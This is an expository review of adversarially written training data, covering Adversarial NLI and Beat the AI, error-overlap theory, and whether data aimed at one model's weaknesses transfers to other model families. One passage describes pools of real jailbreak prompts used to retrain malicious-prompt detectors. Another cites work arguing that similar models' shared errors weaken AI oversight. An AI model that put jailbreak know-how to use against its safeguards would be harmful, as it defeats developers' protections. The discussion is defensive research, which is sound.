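# Training a model on adversarial examples aimed at its own weaknesses, and whether the data helps other model families

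## Adversarial training data and the question of transfer

Adversarial training data consists of examples that people or programs wrote or selected because a particular machine-learning model gets them wrong but people can get them right. Researchers use this data to build harder tests and to train models in the hope of fixing the weaknesses it exposes. The target model is the one the examples were meant to fool, and the trained model is the one that later learns from them. They may be the same model or quite different ones. The question of transfer is whether data aimed at one model's weaknesses also helps another model.

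*Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Nie, Williams and colleagues, includes an example based on a short news item about a motorcyclist who had left the road, hit a lamppost and was critically ill in hospital. A paid online worker had to write a sentence that the news item makes definitely true, but that the model would misjudge. The worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary.", and the model classed this as neither definitely true nor definitely false. Two other people read both texts and agreed with the worker, who explained the model's error by noting that lampposts don't typically move.

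The news item, the sentence and the correct label make up one labelled example. A model training on such an example receives the two texts as input and adjusts its parameters to predict the correct label, here "definitely true". Nie and colleagues kept this example for their development set, which they used to choose between versions of a model, and put thousands of similar failures into a training set.

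### The two tasks and their scores

Most of the controlled experiments use one of two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), the task in the lamppost example, in which a model reads a context and a hypothesis and labels the hypothesis as entailment (definitely correct given the context), contradiction (definitely incorrect) or neutral (neither). Entailment is looser here than in logic, requiring only that a human reader would normally draw the inference. Models are scored on accuracy, and guessing gets about 33% when the labels are balanced. The training data often comes from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 human-written pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

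The other task is extractive question answering, in which the model reads a passage and a question and marks the stretch of the passage that answers the question. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The model should return "gravity" when asked what causes precipitation to fall. SQuAD contains 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The people who wrote them, like those who wrote SNLI's examples, were not trying to fool a model. Data written this way is called standard data.

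Question answering has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the model returned:

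F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "New York" and the model returns "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but exact match (EM) is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the reported F1 is the average over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD at 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. People scored below 100 mostly because they disagreed about whether to include inessential words.

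### The collection loop

For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and put it online. A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the same question, and the system computed the F1 score between the two answers. If the score was above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. Otherwise the worker won and the question went into the data set. The researchers chose this threshold so that answering "New York City" instead of "New York" would still count as a win for the model.

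Workers see each of the model's answers, so they can probe the model and adapt. One question in *Beat the AI* asks which of two former chairs was elected earlier. The passage lists three former chairs with their election years, but the answer isn't stated directly, so a reader has to compare 1988 with 1997.

The model's answer can also be marked wrong because the worker wrote an ambiguous question or highlighted the wrong answer, so the loop includes a check by other people. Bartolo and colleagues had at least three other people answer every question in the validation and test sets, and dropped any question for which none of those answers matched the writer's. About 88% of the questions aimed at the weakest target model passed, compared with 83% for the strongest. They did not check the training questions this way, but reviewed samples of each worker's output instead. The training sets therefore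 probably contain some questions that nobody could answer as intended, and more of them where the target model was strong, although the check also rejects some valid questions.

Nie and colleagues ran a similar loop for NLI. The writer received a context and a target label, and had five attempts (ten in later rounds) to write a hypothesis that the model would mislabel. Two people then verified each success, and a third broke ties.

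Projects differ in which examples they keep. *Beat the AI* kept only the model's failures. Nie and colleagues reserved their development and test sets for verified failures, but their training set also included attempts that the model got right. Fewer than one in ten of the examples they collected were verified failures, so the target model answered most of the "adversarial" training set correctly. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues likewise let workers submit any valid question, and paid a bonus for each one that beat the model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues built one training set from the failures alone and another from a random sample of all attempts. They could then ask how much of any effect comes from the model's failures and how much from the way people write when they are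 trying to cause one.

The last step is to train a model on the resulting data, either alone or mixed with standard data. Some projects then put the new model online and begin another round.

### Filtering, active learning and computed perturbations

Filtering an existing data set based on a model's failures also produces adversarial data, but the model is usually used only after the writing is finished. SWAG and HotpotQA, two well-known language data sets, were built this way. Their writers could not look at a mistake and aim the next question at it, a difference that Bartolo and colleagues stress in *Beat the AI*.

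In active learning, an algorithm selects inputs from an unlabelled pool, often those a model is least certain about, and people label them. In the collection loop, people write the inputs themselves. Active learning also has a transfer problem, because the selected examples can suit the model used to select them better than they suit a later model.

Computed perturbations come from a program rather than a writer. The program takes an input that a neural network classifies correctly and searches for a very small change that makes the network wrong. In a picture, this can be a shift in pixel values too slight for people to notice. An early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), tested for transfer and found that images altered to fool one network were also hard for networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, though considerably less so. More recently, *Deepfake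 detectors are DUMB* (2026) trains detectors of forged images on perturbations, including some computed on stand-in models. A perturbed picture means the same to a person as the original did, whereas the lamppost sentence is a new statement with its own meaning. Findings about transfer for perturbations therefore need not hold for written examples.

### Which models are close relatives

Most of the controlled evidence dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns six models. All except BiDAF are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These five first learn from a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of a task (fine-tuning).

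- BiDAF is the oldest design. It uses LSTMs, networks that process a text one word after another, and lacks the large-scale pretraining of the others.
- BERT learns in pretraining to fill in hidden words and, as *BERT* (2018) explains, to judge whether one piece of text follows another.
- RoBERTa has BERT's architecture and a changed recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped the next-sentence task and trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text where BERT had 16.
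- ELECTRA also has nearly the same architecture as BERT. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, had a small second network swap some words for plausible alternatives, and trained the main network to tell for each word whether it was original or swapped.
- ALBERT is a variant of BERT that, as *ALBERT* (2019) describes, shares one set of parameters across its layers.
- XLNet hides words by blocking the network's attention to them, where BERT puts a blank in their place. Nie and colleagues included it as an example of a different architecture.

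Here, a model family is a group of models that share both an architecture and a pretraining recipe. BERT and RoBERTa are separate families by this definition, but they are very similar, and ELECTRA and ALBERT are fairly similar to them. XLNet is less similar, although it was pretrained on the same text as the large version of ELECTRA. BiDAF is much less similar. Transfer from BERT to RoBERTa is thus an easy case, and finding it is only weak evidence that the data would also transfer between models with little in common.

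All six are also small and limited by 2026 standards. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, and the models in these experiments pick a label or mark a span of text. Current language models are far larger and write free text, so the older results need checking against work from 2025 and 2026.

### Three questions that are often run together

The claim that adversarial data "works" can mean that it helps the target model, helps other model families, or improves results on non-adversarial tests. A study can support one of these claims without settling the other two.

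The exact copy of the target model that was online got every retained failure wrong, by construction, so researchers have to measure any repair on new questions. Some of the failures will be accidents of a single training run, which a second copy trained on the same material from a different random start would not repeat. Others reveal a blind spot, a kind of input on which the model fails repeatably. Data aimed at a blind spot gives the model something to learn, but an example that records an accident may be no more useful than any other hard example.

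For other families, the useful distinction is between self-adversarial data, which trains the same kind of model that it was written against, and cross-adversarial data, which trains a different kind. A direct comparison of the two can mislead, because one data set may simply be better than the other and one model may simply be a better learner. Suppose there are two families, A and B, and a single test for both. Let s(A, B) be the score of A after training on data written against B. The self-advantage, meaning the extra gain from self-adversarial data once those overall differences are removed, is then

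½ × { [s(A, A) − s(A, B)] + [s(B, B) − s(B, A)] }

An example with invented numbers shows why this is necessary. Suppose A scores 50 with its own data and 46 with B's, while B scores 58 with its own data and 60 with A's. Tailored data would seem to add four points if only A were tested, and to lower the score by two if only B were. The formula gives a self-advantage of one point. The rest of each difference arises because the data written against A produces scores three points higher, averaged across both models.

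The choice of test also affects the measured benefit. If the same loop produces both the training set and the test set, the two resemble each other in style and in the types of question that workers found effective. A model can improve on such a test by learning these shared features. It could still do worse on ordinary tests, whose questions people wrote without trying to fool a model, or on tests from an unfamiliar source or subject, such as biomedical papers or school textbooks. Kaushik and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear when training on adversarial data produces more robust models, and they designed their study largely around this problem.

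The answers matter in practice because the data is expensive and stays in use after the models it targeted have been replaced. Collecting the 36,000 questions in *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000. The study by Kaushik and colleagues cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilot studies, and its data was then released publicly. By 2021, *Models in the Loop* was already using an ELECTRA model trained partly on the *Beat the AI* questions, which had been written to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

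Developers of defences for large language models share data in a similar way. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trains some of its models on harmful prompts and responses from another group's 2024 paper. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a detector of malicious prompts. Its starting pool combines public benchmarks, private findings, entries from hacking-style contests and real jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The pool presumably mixes attacks on many models. If attacks aimed at a model's own weaknesses were much better training data than attacks aimed at other models, developers would have reason to pay for a fresh collection with every new model. If the difference is small, they can reuse old data and spend the money on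 more variety or better checking.

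## What theory predicts about self-targeted and borrowed data

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 ordinary questions. A gets 200 wrong, B gets 150 wrong, and they both miss 90 of the same questions. If researchers collect the 200 questions A missed as training data, B will already answer 110 of them (55%) correctly. It will get the other 90 (45%) wrong, which is three times its 15% error rate on all 1,000 questions.

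Borrowed (cross-adversarial) data is thus richer in B's errors than standard data whenever P(B wrong | A wrong), the probability that B fails a question given that A fails it, is higher than P(B wrong). The ratio of the two is

P(both wrong) / (P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)) = 0.09 / (0.20 × 0.15) = 3

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the models would share only 30 errors and the ratio would be 1. A's failures would be no more useful than a random sample for finding B's errors. The ratio is the same in both directions, so A gets 60% of B's failures wrong, compared with 20% of ordinary questions. Data made of A's failures also leaves out the 60 of B's 150 failures that A answers correctly.

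In this model, a writer draws at random from the target model's errors. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) make the same assumption in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, where they define adversarial data as the distribution of ordinary inputs restricted to those the model gets wrong. They call this an idealisation. Real writers reuse tricks that have worked, and some of their questions would rarely appear in an ordinary collection, so the overlap in a real adversarial data set may be higher or lower than on ordinary questions.

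### Why separate models share errors

Engineers of critical software met the same problem in the 1980s. One way to guard against bugs is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. This works well if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they generally won't, even if the teams work entirely apart, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

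P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the rate for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same mathematics fits model families if each training run counts as one version. θ_A(x) is then the share of training runs of family A that would get question x wrong. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the formula for versions built by two different methods, which here become two families:

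P(B wrong | A wrong) = E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / E[θ_A]

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both families. In the example it is 0.06, and 0.15 + 0.06/0.20 gives the 45%. If the questions that are hard for one family are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and borrowed data contains fewer of B's errors than standard data.

For two training runs of the same family, the variance of θ_A replaces the covariance. Some failures happen by chance in one training run and don't recur in another. Suppose a fresh copy of A fails on only 140 of the 200 examples that A fails on. Then 70% of the self-adversarial data, rather than 100%, captures the family's errors, compared with 60% of the data aimed at B. A's own data therefore leads by 10 percentage points, rather than the 40 we would get if we ignored chance failures.

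The theory also says something about the direction of the effect. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, and expanding the square gives

½ × (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) ≥ E[θ_A θ_B]

Averaged over two families, a pair of models from the same family shares at least as many errors on a common pool of questions as a pair with one model from each. The difference is half the squared gap between the two families' failure probabilities, averaged over the questions. If the training value of a question depended only on whether the trained model gets it wrong, self-adversarial data should have a small advantage over borrowed data when the families are close relatives, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and a larger one when they have little in common.

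### Why an error may resist training

In the main model of Popov and Littlewood, a programmer who sees a failure removes the underlying fault, which also repairs every other input that the fault affected. Training gives no such guarantee. *Beyond Solvability*, a paper on reinforcement learning for large language models, scores each training task with a product of two factors, roughly

(1 − average reward early in training) × max(0, change in reward as training proceeds)

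The first factor measures room for improvement, and the second measures whether training produces any improvement. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) reports that the product of the two works better than either factor alone. The error-overlap model covers only the first factor, so it misses cases where a question leaves plenty of room for improvement but training on it doesn't improve the model.

Bad labels are the simplest case. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and both models give the true answer but are marked wrong. These questions make up 3% of the ordinary sample, 15% of A's failures and 20% of B's, so B would train on a higher proportion of mislabelled questions with its own data than with A's. A more accurate target model makes fewer genuine errors, so bad labels account for a larger share of its failures. This fits the lower pass rate that Bartolo and colleagues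 found for questions aimed at their strongest model. Bad labels also exaggerate the overlap between the two models' failures, since only 60 of the 90 shared errors are real.

Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result for repeated data collection. Suppose a share δ of inputs has random labels, and training always leaves the model with some error up to ε. If δ is larger than ε, the randomly labelled inputs come to make up at least a constant share of the training data, for a number of rounds that grows with δ/ε. A model trained on that data can do badly on correctly labelled inputs.

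Their more favorable theorem assumes clean labels and starting data that resembles the ordinary distribution. If the first model has an error of about ε, a majority vote of three successive models, each trained on data that includes its predecessors' failures, has an error on the order of ε². An error of 10% would fall to about 1%, times a constant. In the worst case, further rounds don't reduce the error below the order of ε². The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the last model alone, because a retrained model can fix its predecessor's errors and make new ones elsewhere. Most experiments on adversarial data evaluate a single retrained model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in those experiments.

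Other questions have correct labels but need an ability that the model lacks. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found many of these in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tried eight active-learning methods with five models on four data sets, and the methods did no better overall than choosing examples at random. To find out why, they trained a model on a whole data set and tracked the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, the probability stayed low throughout, and wrong labels were too rare to explain this. In one data set, the hard examples required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. In another, they were underspecified ("what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things) or required several steps of reasoning.

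The active-learning methods kept choosing these examples because the models remained uncertain about them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these examples, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. They needed labels for the whole pool to do this, so the procedure can diagnose the problem but can't guide data collection.

Questions that require reading text in pictures complicate the overlap model, because any model that lacks this skill will fail them. They raise P(B wrong | A wrong) without giving either model much to learn. But if B is a newer model that can learn the skill, A's failures may be more useful to B than they were to A. Borrowed data could then help B more than self-adversarial data, even though B makes fewer errors on the borrowed data.

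Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that training methods that favour hard examples often pick ones that are noisy or barely relevant to the task. Their method instead picks the examples that should most reduce the model's error on held-out data. It reached a given accuracy in far fewer training steps, in tests that included BERT.

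Finally, selecting only failures changes the overall makeup of the training set. A's 200 failures leave out the 800 questions that A answers correctly, including kinds of question that A handles well only because its earlier training contained many of them. If A trains on the failures alone, it may lose some of its ability to answer those questions. Mixing in standard data reduces this risk but dilutes the new examples.

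### Missing coverage or inability to learn

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model saw too few examples of that kind or couldn't have learned from them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, devised a test to distinguish these causes. They started with a model that had been trained on a standard data set and did much worse on a challenge set. They trained it further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, then tested it again on held-out questions from both sets.

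If the model now does well on both tests, its original training data probably didn't cover enough cases. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the score on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge test, that suggests the two data sets conflict in some way.

Liu and colleagues observed all three outcomes. They tested two inference models older than BERT, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. One challenge set added "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true". After training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on both sets and kept its accuracy on the original test. On hypotheses with misspelled words, neither model improved much, and a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better.

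The third outcome appeared on a set of numerical problems. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, and the other model did so with 750, but both became substantially worse on the original test. Neither had learned arithmetic. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind correctly label 82% of the set.

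The reading-comprehension results were similar. In Adversarial SQuAD, a program adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, probably by learning to ignore the last sentence, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%.

The two models tested showed similar trends on each challenge set, which helps in predicting transfer. If an error comes from a gap in training data that both models share, examples that fill the gap should help both, and it shouldn't matter much which model they were meant to fool. If the error comes from a limit of the target model's design, training on its own adversarial data won't fix it. Self-targeted data can help much more than borrowed data only if the errors are specific to one model family and that family can learn to avoid them. Differences in pretraining could produce such errors,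 but the experiments with these older models don't show how common they are.

The test has limits too. Programs generated the challenge examples, mostly by applying one trick many times, while people write more varied examples. A model that doesn't adapt to 1,000 examples might still adapt to 50,000.

### What active learning shows about borrowed data

Researchers have tested borrowed training data more often in active learning than with adversarially written examples. The comparison is imperfect, because the examples a model is uncertain about aren't always ones it gets wrong. But in active learning every example comes from the same pool, so it's easier to isolate the effect of the model that chose them.

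Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used one model to select training examples and then trained a second model on them. The models classified film and product reviews as positive or negative, separated subjective from objective sentences, and sorted questions by subject. The classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM), which works from word counts; a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words; and an LSTM. Each model began with a random 2.5% of the pool and then repeatedly added the examples that its selection rule ranked highest. They trained every model on the examples selected by every other model and on random samples of the same size, and averaged the results over ten runs.

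Training a model on examples it chose itself gave better results than training it on random examples in 60.9% of the comparisons, but only in 37.5% when another model chose the examples. On the subjectivity task, for example, the LSTM reached 87.6% accuracy with examples it chose, 86.7% with random examples and 85.8% with examples the CNN chose.

Results were better in named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations in a text, where both kinds of data consistently beat random samples. On one of the two collections, a network scored 85.2 F1 when trained on data chosen by a quite different model, compared with 84.9 on data it chose itself and 84.6 on random data. Transfer therefore does not always fail, even between dissimilar models.

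Later studies used transformers. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) had BERT and ELECTRA choose training examples for each other on a named-entity task. Each did worse with the other's choices than with its own, although the two models are about the same size and have nearly the same architecture. BERT did as well with examples chosen by DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate it, as with its own, but ELECTRA did worse. Models with similar confidence choose similar examples, and on a news-classification task, each model's confidence across examples was nearly always closest to that of its own smaller imitation or the larger model it imitated.

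Tsvigun and colleagues also found a way round the problem. DistilBERT chose the examples for people to label, BERT trained on them and labelled the rest of the pool, and a filter removed the labels that looked wrong. ELECTRA then trained on both the human labels and BERT's, and did about as well as when it chose the examples itself. More data can apparently make up for a poor match between data and model, even when a different model supplies the labels.

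*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest reply to Lowell and colleagues, and its results are more optimistic. The researchers tested every transfer among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with four classification data sets and three selection methods. Data chosen by another model beat random data in 40 of 72 cases, made no significant difference in 15 and did worse in 17. Data a model chose for itself beat random data in 25 of 36 cases and did worse in two. When the researchers excluded the stage before a model had 500 labelled examples, data chosen by another model beat random data in 56 of 72 cases and did worse in five, while data a model chose for itself did better in 33 of 36 and worse in one.

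These results are compatible with the drop between BERT and ELECTRA because the two studies use different baselines. Jelenić and colleagues compare borrowed data with random data, while Tsvigun and colleagues emphasize the comparison with data the trained model chose itself. Borrowed data can be better than random data and worse than the model's own choices. The overlap model also predicts this ordering when the ratio is above 1.

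Jelenić and colleagues also measured how similar the examples were that two models chose at each step. Transfer tended to work better when the examples were more similar, but the correlations between mismatch and transfer were weak, from −0.11 to −0.38. The selection method significantly affected the mismatch, while the choice of model pair did not. Data selected for both uncertainty and variety transferred best, beating random data in 20 of 24 cases, compared with 10 for data selected for uncertainty alone. By analogy, adversarial questions that cover many kinds of error may transfer better than ones that repeat a few successful tricks, whichever model they were written to fool.

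*Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) provides further evidence that one model can select training data for another. In image and text classification, small, quickly trained networks selected data for larger ones, and the final error was often within 0.1% of what the large model achieved with its own selection. Many of the small networks were cut-down versions of the large ones, though, so the result is stronger evidence about related models than about unrelated families.

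### Calculating the self-advantage

A little algebra shows why the self-advantage formula removes overall differences between data sets and between models. Let G(m, d) be the gain of trained model m from data written against model d: its score on one fixed test after training on the data, minus its score without it. Written with gains, the formula is

½ × [G(A,A) + G(B,B) − G(A,B) − G(B,A)]

Now split each gain into three parts. L(m) is how well model m learns from any data of this sort, Q(d) is how good data set d is for any model, and H(m, d) is whatever is particular to the pairing. Then

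G(A,A) + G(B,B) = L(A) + Q(A) + L(B) + Q(B) + H(A,A) + H(B,B)

G(A,B) + G(B,A) = L(A) + Q(B) + L(B) + Q(A) + H(A,B) + H(B,A)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes every L and every Q, and leaves only the pairing terms. Each model's score without the data also cancels, so plain scores give the same answer as gains. A comparison of just two results doesn't have this property:

G(A,A) − G(A,B) = Q(A) − Q(B) + H(A,A) − H(A,B)

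G(A,A) − G(B,A) = L(A) − L(B) + H(A,A) − H(B,A)

The results of Lowell and colleagues show that the leftover Q and L terms can mislead. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of their CNN and LSTM after training on 20% of the pool, chosen by uncertainty, and the self-advantage calculated from these figures.

| Task | CNN, own choices | CNN, LSTM's choices | LSTM, own choices | LSTM, CNN's choices | Self-advantage (points) |
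|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 0.60 |
| Subjectivity | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.8 | 0.80 |
| Question subjects | 77.3 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 0.80 |
| Product reviews | 74.8 | 71.5 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 1.55 |

On product reviews, the CNN does 3.3 points better with its own choices than with the LSTM's, while the LSTM does 0.2 points worse with its own than with the CNN's. Much of the CNN's apparent benefit arises because its choices were better training data, by an average of 1.75 points across the two models. But on question subjects, the CNN does better with the LSTM's choices. With half as much data, the advantage of a model's own choices ranges from −0.40 to 2.15 points across the four tasks, so it is usually positive but small and unstable.

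A model can have a positive self-advantage and still do better with random examples. On product reviews, the LSTM reached 68.0% with random examples, higher than with the examples either model chose.

The cancellation also assumes that the gain is the sum of a learning-ability effect and a data-quality effect. If the two multiply, so that G(m, d) = L(m) × Q(d), the formula gives ½ × (L(A) − L(B)) × (Q(A) − Q(B)), which is nonzero whenever the models differ in both. If A is the better learner and also the source of the better data, the formula gives a positive self-advantage even though no special match exists. Scores near the top of the scale also distort the result, because a strong model has little room to show a gain.

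All four results have to come from the same test. If researchers tested A on questions written against A, and B on questions written against B, each model's own training data would resemble its test, which would look like a self-advantage. A single test written against A distorts the comparison less, because it favours the data written against A for both trained models. That effect shows up as a difference in data quality and largely cancels when the models are compared.

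Chance differences between data sets are another difficulty. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports that test scores varied considerably across 100 fine-tuning subsets of 500 examples each. Retraining a model several times on one data set doesn't average out this variation, and most adversarial projects collect only one data set per target model.

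Biologists use the same calculation to test whether a disease is adapted to its local hosts. In *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population*, researchers infected several barley populations with several pathogen populations. Their statistical model has a term for each plant population, a term for each pathogen population and a term for pairs from the same place. They compared the last term with the variation among population pairings rather than among individual plants, because local adaptation is a claim about populations.

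By the same reasoning, a claim about model families needs several families, and thousands of extra test questions can't replace them. Two families give four results but only one pairing contrast, so there is no way to tell how large such contrasts are when no special match exists. Three families give nine results. The self-advantage is then the average score of models trained on their own data minus the average score of models trained on borrowed data, and there are three other independent pairing contrasts to compare it with.

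## How far model families share the same errors

The overlap formula depends on how often two models fail on the same examples. Researchers can measure this without training any models, by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. These comparisons can show whether adversarial examples aimed at one model would expose another model's errors, but not whether training on those examples would remove the errors.

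### Measures of overlap

In the earlier example, A misses 200 of 1,000 questions, B misses 150, and they both miss 90. Researchers describe such a result in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Value if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (both right or both wrong) | (740 + 90) / 1,000 | 83% | 71% |
| Error consistency | (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) | 0.41 | 0 |
| Error correlation | 0.06 / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) | 0.42 | 0 |
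| Shared errors as a share of all errors (Jaccard overlap) | 90 / 260 | 35% | 9% |
| Share of A's failures that B also fails | 90 / 200 | 45% | 15% |

Raw agreement is misleading as a measure of shared errors because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Two models with unrelated errors agree on 50% of questions if each is right half the time, on 82% if each is right 90% of the time, and on 98% if each is right 99% of the time. Raw disagreement can mislead too. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions in a large multiple-choice test, and that even models of similar accuracy often differed. But two models that are each right 80% of the time and err independently would differ on at least 32% of questions, so models that seem to disagree often can still share more errors than chance would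 produce.

Error consistency measures how much two models agree beyond chance, as a fraction of the largest amount possible. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement and also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

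When examples built against model A are used to train model B, the most direct measure of shared errors is the share of the questions A gets wrong that B also gets wrong. B can learn from any question it gets wrong, even if its answer differs from A's. If their wrong answers match, that suggests the two models have the same misconception.

### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give about 13% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

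Random choice is a weak baseline, because all models tend to pick some of the same wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that keeps each model's pattern of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 still matched the wrong answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than this baseline predicts. The excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7, but there were only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong.

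Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Newer models fit this pattern. *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of financial text classification, includes results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 483 passages. Each model misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same for both. Each model therefore misclassified 77% of the passages that the other got wrong, compared with 7% of all passages.

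Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. On a standard test, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight judge (one whose parameters are public) was 0.07.

This difference affects how useful old adversarial data is. The frontier judges erred on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%. These averages imply that a frontier judge would fail about 14% of the pairs that a small judge fails and about 48% of the pairs that another frontier judge fails. If the same holds for other tasks, a strong model will fail many of the examples that another strong model fails, but it will fail the examples collected from a weak model's errors only slightly more often than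 ordinary ones.

Wrong reference answers exaggerate overlap and may account for part of the trend. If two judges make unrelated mistakes on 8% of pairs and 3% of the reference answers are wrong, the bad labels alone produce an error correlation of about 0.22. For judges that are wrong 34% of the time, that correlation is only about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the average correlation hardly changed, but they ran this check on the small judges, where little effect would be expected. They also adjusted the frontier correlations for how hard the small judges found each pair, which made almost no difference on the same test. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the adjustment may not catch every bad label.

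### The effect of belonging to the same family

The evidence that models from one developer share more errors is weaker. Using a regression, Kim and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there, with agreement 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

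Several results from 2026 show no family effect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 among three Gemini models, about the same as the 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

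These comparisons count a developer's models as one family, even though they can differ greatly in size and training data. That is too loose for the adversarial-data question, because self-adversarial data is used to train another copy of the target model. Hossain and colleagues tested a closer case by training the same Qwen judge twice with different random seeds. The two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At an error rate of 38%, roughly the average for their trained judges, a second copy would fail on about 61% of the items the first copy failed on, and a different model would fail on about 53%. This is a small advantage for self-adversarial data, similar in size to the one in the earlier theoretical example, and it rests on one pair of training runs.

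Models that differ more in design do seem to share fewer errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares encoders, such as BERT, with decoders, which generate text. When classifying political and social documents, encoders and decoders shared more than twice as many errors as expected by chance, but substantially fewer than decoders shared with each other. Data written against BERT-era models may therefore match the weaknesses of current language models less well than it matched those of other models of its time.

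In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers on distorted pictures, including some overlaid with patterns of circles or polygons. They report that the same variant of an attack tended to be the most damaging for every model in a family, and conclude that an attacker who knows only a model's family can choose a nearly optimal attack.

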